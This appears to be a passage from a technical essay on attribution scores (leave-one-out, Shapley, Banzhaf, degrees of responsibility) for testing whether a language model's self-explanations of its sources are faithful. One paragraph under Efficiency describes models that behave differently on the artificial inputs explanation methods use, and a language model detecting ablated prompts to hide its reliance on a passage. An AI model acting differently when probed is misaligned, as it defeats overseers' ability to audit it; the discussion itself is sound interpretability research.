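Nguyen and colleagues also prove that sufficiency depends on which inputs one considers likely. If two inputs fit the same explanation but lead to different answers, the explanation is sufficient when only one of them occurs, but not when both do. In the film example, "C" is sufficient if every context that contains C also names the director, but not if C sometimes appears without A and B.

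### Choosing the related inputs

Prediction has the same dependence on the choice of inputs. Suppose an observer takes each explanation of the film answer as a list of passages that must all be present for the model to say "Bergen". The table shows how many predictions would be right for different sets of related contexts, leaving passage D in place throughout:

| Related contexts | "C" | "A and C" | "A, B and C" |
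|---|---|---|---|
| One of A, B and C missing | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Only one of A, B and C present | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All eight combinations | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

"C" is the best explanation if each related context lacks one passage, as in leave-one-out, and the worst if each contains only one. The link to the scoring rules is exact when an explanation gives one number per passage and the observer adds up the numbers. The weight given to each context then determines which rule's scores predict best, as in the regressions behind ContextCite and KernelSHAP, so choosing the related contexts amounts to choosing the rule.

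Unlike the three rules, a prediction test does not require an explanation to be a list or a set of numbers. The explanation "C, together with A or B" predicts every case in the table correctly, so it gets a full score whichever contexts the researcher selects. The selection affects only the ranking of incomplete or wrong explanations.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of NSG depends on the choice of related questions. They used real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Like removing passages in pairs, this can reveal when two features were each enough for the answer, but not when three were. The NSG of Qwen 3 32B fell when the researchers allowed differences in up to three or five features. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that similarity is a stable basis for such tests, since removing a comma can change a model's output.

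Using real records avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties whose menopause began after 40. But correlated features also tend to change together across the related questions. If a model uses only the menopause feature but explains its answer by the patient's age, the explanation can still help an observer predict its answers, so a prediction test on real records could reward it. Age is a null segment here, because changing it alone would never affect the model's answer, and its leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores would all be zero.

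## Arguments for and against requiring each axiom

An axiom is worth requiring if a ground truth that violates it would cause a check to accept false self-explanations or reject true ones. Many published arguments for the axioms were made for other purposes, such as dividing costs, and not all of them apply to claims about what an answer relied on.

### Efficiency

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, defend efficiency, which they call completeness, with the example of a firm that buys goods abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. One simple method multiplies each variable's change by the final values of the other two, attributing 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange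 rate. The total is 130.5, but spending rose by only 86, a mismatch they consider hard to interpret.

However, the three figures are leave-one-out scores, and each is the correct amount the firm would have saved if one variable had not changed. For example, spending would have been 82.5 lower if the price had stayed at 1. The Shapley values would be 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which do add up to 86. The firm needs figures that add up to the total to divide the blame between its departments, but none of the Shapley values is the amount saved by keeping one variable unchanged.

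A self-explanation usually does not divide credit among passages, and two passages can each be necessary for the same answer. A faithfulness check therefore needs the efficiency axiom only for claims about shares, such as "mostly C". This fits the view of Dubey and colleagues that efficiency belongs to fair division.

Efficiency also determines what the scores explain. Kumar and colleagues point out that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that Shapley values together explain why the output was v(N) rather than v(∅). When the inputs are documents in a context, this means comparing the model's answer with the one it would give with no documents, but a user is more likely to wonder what would change without one particular document.

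Kumar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Suppose a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The film example has the same structure, with passage C as the temperature and A and B as the mutations. Leave-one-out picks the explanation that people prefer, although C alone gives a reader no link to the film.

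Requiring efficiency also has a drawback, because it forces a semivalue to give nearly empty contexts as much weight as nearly full ones. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack that exploits such unusual inputs. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on ordinary inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP uses, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair. A language model that detected ablated prompts could also behave differently on them, which would conceal its reliance on a passage. Detection would probably be harder with one passage missing than with most of the context missing.

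A weaker axiom requires the scores to add up to a fixed amount, which may depend on the model and the input. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses it to keep scores within bounds and to rule out a method that gives every feature zero. For checking self-explanations, the projection axiom rules out that method without fixing a total.

### Symmetry

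If two passages have the same effect on v in every combination, v provides no basis for ranking one above the other. A rule that violates symmetry would have to rank them by something arbitrary, such as their labels.

Symmetry can give A and B equal scores even when the model used A, not B, for the director's name. In that case v lacks the information needed to tell them apart, and dropping the axiom would not supply it. A finer v can. Nematov and colleagues, for example, used the probability of the exact wording as v, which gave two near-duplicates different scores without violating symmetry.

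Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to relax symmetry by using causal knowledge. The researcher averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose the festival programme (B) copied the director's name from the review (A). Three of the six orders of A, B and C put A before B. C completes the answer in two of them and A in one, so C scores 2/3, A scores 1/3 and B scores 0.

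The scores still add up to 1, and the copy gets no credit. But they depend heavily on how much the researcher knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation. They also don't show which source the model used, since it could have taken the name from the programme even if the review was written first.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they carry largely the same information. ("Complete" cannot mean efficient here, since a ranking has no sum.) The proof, which was checked in the proof assistant Lean, assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank such features differently. The result does not rule out a satisfactory treatment of copies for self-explanations, because a self-explanation is about one particular model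 and can be checked even if other models that might have been trained would rank the features differently.

### Null segments and scores of zero

Few people would credit a passage that never changes v. The disagreement Kumar and colleagues describe is about how to define v when one feature predicts another. If v fills in missing features with values predicted from the remaining ones, a feature the model ignores can get credit for helping to predict the missing ones. Some researchers welcome this because it can expose stand-ins for a protected characteristic such as race, while others find it paradoxical.

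For self-explanations, it would be a mistake to have a second language model replace each missing passage with its best guess from the remaining text. Passage D, about the festival's car park, might help that model guess that the missing text was about a film director. D could then get a positive score even if the answering model ignored it. Deleting the missing passages avoids this problem.

The converse of the axiom, that a score of zero means no influence, is more controversial, though researchers often rely on it. For example, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a clinical trial's result, in a study cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the converse mandatory by requiring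 a feature's score to be non-zero exactly when the feature is relevant, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Leave-one-out fails this requirement, as the film example showed.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, showed that Shapley values can fail it too. Their proof applies to classifiers whose features are all 0 or 1. They define v(S) as the classifier's average output when the features in S keep their values, with equal weight on every combination of values for the other features. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values guarantees the output.

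Under these conditions, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, and a relevant one can have a value of zero. Both can happen for the same input, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* extends the last result to functions with any number of such features.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. When all three features are 1, the output is 1. The minimal sufficient sets are then {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 0. Fixing x₁ at 1 raises the average output by 1/4 when only x₂ is already fixed, lowers it by 1/4 when only x₃ is, and doesn't change it otherwise.

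These minimal sufficient sets have the same structure as those in the film example, with x₂ in the place of C. If v is instead 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for the rest, the Shapley values are those of the film example:

| Definition of v(S) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The misleading zero therefore comes from v, not from the Shapley formula. The critics later reached the same conclusion. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggested that some sets of features should not count. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues, including Huang and Marques-Silva, kept the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas and changed v to the second definition in the table. This change can require a great deal of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva had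 pointed out that if Shapley values were zero only for irrelevant features, computing them would also determine which features are relevant, a problem with no known fast solution for some kinds of classifier.

An ablation test of context segments runs the model without a passage rather than averaging over all the texts that could have replaced it. If the value function v is yes-or-no and adding passages never lowers it, Shapley and Banzhaf values are positive for relevant passages and zero for all others, so Huang and Marques-Silva's two basic failures cannot occur.

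When v is the probability of an answer, a passage can have a positive score without affecting which answer the model prefers. Suppose the model answers "Bergen" with probability 0.7 given passages A and C, and adding another passage raises this to 0.9. A self-explanation that names the added passage is correct if it says the passage raised the model's confidence, but wrong if it says the answer depended on it.

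A yes-or-no v has the opposite weakness, since it treats all insufficient sets alike. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, give a set partial credit based on how many ways of overturning the prediction it rules out. The film answer fails if C is missing, or if both A and B are. In the unweighted version of their method, a set gets half a point for preventing each of these failures. Shapley and Banzhaf then both give 1/2 to C and 1/4 each to A and B, so the name and the birthplace get equal credit in total. This is an attractive way to credit the sources, but v no longer describes the model's behaviour, because A alone is worth 1/2 even though the model cannot answer from it.

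### Linearity

Sun and Sundararajan defend additivity, the main part of linearity, as a form of consistency. If a process consists of independent parts whose results add up, scoring the parts separately and adding the scores should give the same result as scoring the whole. This is convenient for language models because a researcher who samples several answers to the same prompt can score each one and average the scores, which gives the same result as scoring the average v.

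Kumar and colleagues object to requiring additivity, arguing that the sum of two games has little meaning. They quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. The objection is fair for self-explanations, since a model's list of its sources does not describe the sum of two value functions.

But some axiom has to tie the scores to the size of the effects. Kumar and colleagues show this with a rule that gives null features zero and divides the total equally among the others. The rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-segment axiom. In the film example, A, B and C would each get 1/3. In a context where one passage raised the probability of the answer by 0.89 and another by 0.01, each would get 0.45. Linearity rules this out, but other axioms can too.

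Another of their examples is meant to show that Shapley values are uninformative for models that are far from additive. If a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even when one is much larger than the others. The example is much less convincing for context segments, which are present or absent and have no size, because equal scores are correct when an answer needs every passage.

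### Merging

The merging property is most useful when the boundaries between segments are arbitrary. A model may write that it relied on "the part about delivery", which could be one sentence or three. The property matters less if the explanation names whole documents, which the researcher can score directly.

Kumar and colleagues describe a related problem in which adding an exact copy of one feature changes the Shapley values of the others, even though the model's predictions on real data stay the same. Two audits of the same model could therefore disagree because one included the copy. In the film example without B, the answer requires both A and C, and C scores 1/2 under both Shapley and Banzhaf. Adding B, which repeats the name, raises C's score to 2/3 under Shapley and 3/4 under Banzhaf.

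Only one of the three rules has the merging property, and the copy changes C's score most under that rule. Leave-one-out gives C a score of 1 with or without the copy, but A's score falls from 1 to 0 when the copy is added. The merging property keeps the total for two joined segments stable, while leave-one-out keeps the scores of other segments stable. A researcher who worries about arbitrary boundaries might want either.

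### Impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, attribution methods that are both complete and linear are no better than guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a change in one feature. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs, as efficiency requires. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. This is closer to the projection axiom than to linearity in v. The theorem covers SHAP, which has both properties, but not leave-one-out or Banzhaf scores, which are not complete.

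The theorem also makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond the range the user is asking about, and some baseline inputs fall in the part of the interval outside that range.
2. The possible models include every function that behaves in a given way inside the range and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can usually represent such functions.

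A user might want to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases within the range. For any score and any behaviour within the range, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model with that score and that behaviour. So no test based only on the score can beat guessing on every possible model. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP was close to chance in nearly all cases. Simpler local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

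*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) understates the theorem by describing it as the unsurprising result that a linear model cannot capture a complex one. Two linear pieces outside the range are enough for the theorem to hold, and Bilodeau and colleagues also found that the scores often had the wrong sign for a family of simple polynomials. *Sum-of-Parts* gives its own impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups as the solution. The film example follows the same idea when A and B are removed together.

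Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not directly apply to ablation, because a segment is either present or absent and so has no interval of values around it. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to work for discrete features too, but only if the features take more than a few values.

There is still a similar gap between a segment's Shapley value and the effect of removing that segment. Suppose there are ten passages, and the model gives its answer if it has the first passage or all nine others. Removing the first passage changes nothing, but its Shapley value is 0.9. If the answer instead needs all ten passages, removing the first one loses the answer, but its Shapley value is only 0.1. A Shapley value between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore isn't enough to tell whether "I would not have given this answer without it" is true. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then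 testing the model directly, which here means running it once more without the passage.

Bilodeau and colleagues summarise a related 2022 result by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju as showing that, for any attribution method based on perturbing the input, there is some neighbourhood of inputs in which the attribution does not match the model. The film example shows that this problem also affects context segments. The answer is absent with no passages, with only A and with only C, but it appears with A and C together. A formula that adds one number per passage and matches the first three cases must predict no answer in the fourth. Changing the numbers to match the fourth makes at least one of the others wrong. No set of scores can therefore predict every ablation by addition, so the researcher has to decide which ablations matter for the claim.

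### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation offers another way to handle duplicates. In this theory, an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have been the same without it, roughly as long as the event would have made the difference under some other circumstances. Passage A can therefore count as a cause of the answer "Bergen", because removing A could change the answer if B were missing.

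Chockler and Halpern turned this idea into a score in 2004. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + m), where m is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that event. For a context segment, m is the smallest number of other segments that the researcher must remove before the answer depends on this one. In the film example, C scores 1 because removing it alone loses the answer. A and B score 1/2 each because the researcher has to remove one other passage first. D scores 0.

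Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, adapted this score to the features of a classifier. They find all minimal sets of features whose change would alter the outcome. A feature's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, or zero if no set does. They prove that this is the only score that satisfies five axioms for every monotone v with values of 0 and 1:

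- A feature's score depends only on the size of the smallest such set that contains it, and a smaller set never gives a lower score.
- A feature that can change the outcome alone, and belongs to no larger minimal set, scores 1.
- Relabelling the features does not change their scores.
- A feature that is in none of the minimal sets scores zero.
- When features are joined into one, the new score is at most the sum of the old ones.

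The last axiom is a weaker form of the merging property. Degrees of responsibility do not satisfy merging itself. Joining two duplicate passages gives a score of 1, which equals the sum of their separate scores. Joining two necessary passages also gives 1, but their separate scores add up to 2. The second example shows that they do not satisfy efficiency either.

Degrees of responsibility also violate linearity. As before, v in the film example equals the function for "A and C present", plus the one for "B and C present", minus the one for "A, B and C present". A's degrees of responsibility for these three functions are 1, 0 and 1, so linearity would require A's score for v to be 0, but it is 1/2. Degrees of responsibility do satisfy symmetry, the null-segment axiom and its converse, since every relevant passage gets a positive score.

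Biradar and colleagues (2023) use the name "responsibility index" for almost the reverse measure, which is based on minimal sufficient sets instead of minimal sets whose change alters the outcome. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and needs the money for education, or has a good credit score, or has a large bank balance. For an applicant who meets all these conditions, credit score and balance each get 1, while age and purpose each get 1/2. Under the 2021 definition, all four get 1/3, because the bank would reject the loan only if the credit score, the balance and one of the other two changed.

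The table compares both versions with the three main rules. In the altered film example, C states the answer outright, and A and B together also provide it.

| Segment | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Responsibility, by removal | Responsibility, by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two duplicates | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Each of two necessary passages | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
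| A or B, film example | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C, film example | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A or B, altered example | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C, altered example | 0 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The removal version better matches claims of the form "I would not have given this answer without it". A score of 1 means the claim is true, and a score of 1/2 means it would become true if one particular other passage were missing. Unlike leave-one-out, the removal version never gives a relevant passage a score of zero, and unlike Shapley and Banzhaf, it distinguishes duplicates from necessary passages. The sufficiency version suits claims that a passage was enough. Together, the two versions show that C was necessary in the original film example and sufficient in the altered one.

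Both versions depend only on the smallest set that contains a segment, not on how many other sets contain it. Létoffé and colleagues criticise the sufficiency version for this. In their example, one feature belongs to a single minimal sufficient set of two features, while another belongs to what they count as ten minimal sufficient sets of three. The first feature scores higher, although they think the second is clearly more important. This is a good objection to using the score to rank sources by overall importance, but it matters less for checking whether a particular claim about one source is true.

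Noise is a more serious problem, because a single wrong result can falsely identify a small set whose removal loses the answer. Suppose the run without A and D fails by chance in the film example. The pair then looks like a minimal set, and D's responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2. The same error would raise D's Banzhaf value to only 1/8 and its Shapley value to only 1/12, and would not affect its leave-one-out score. Researchers who use degrees of responsibility should therefore repeat the runs that identify the smallest sets.
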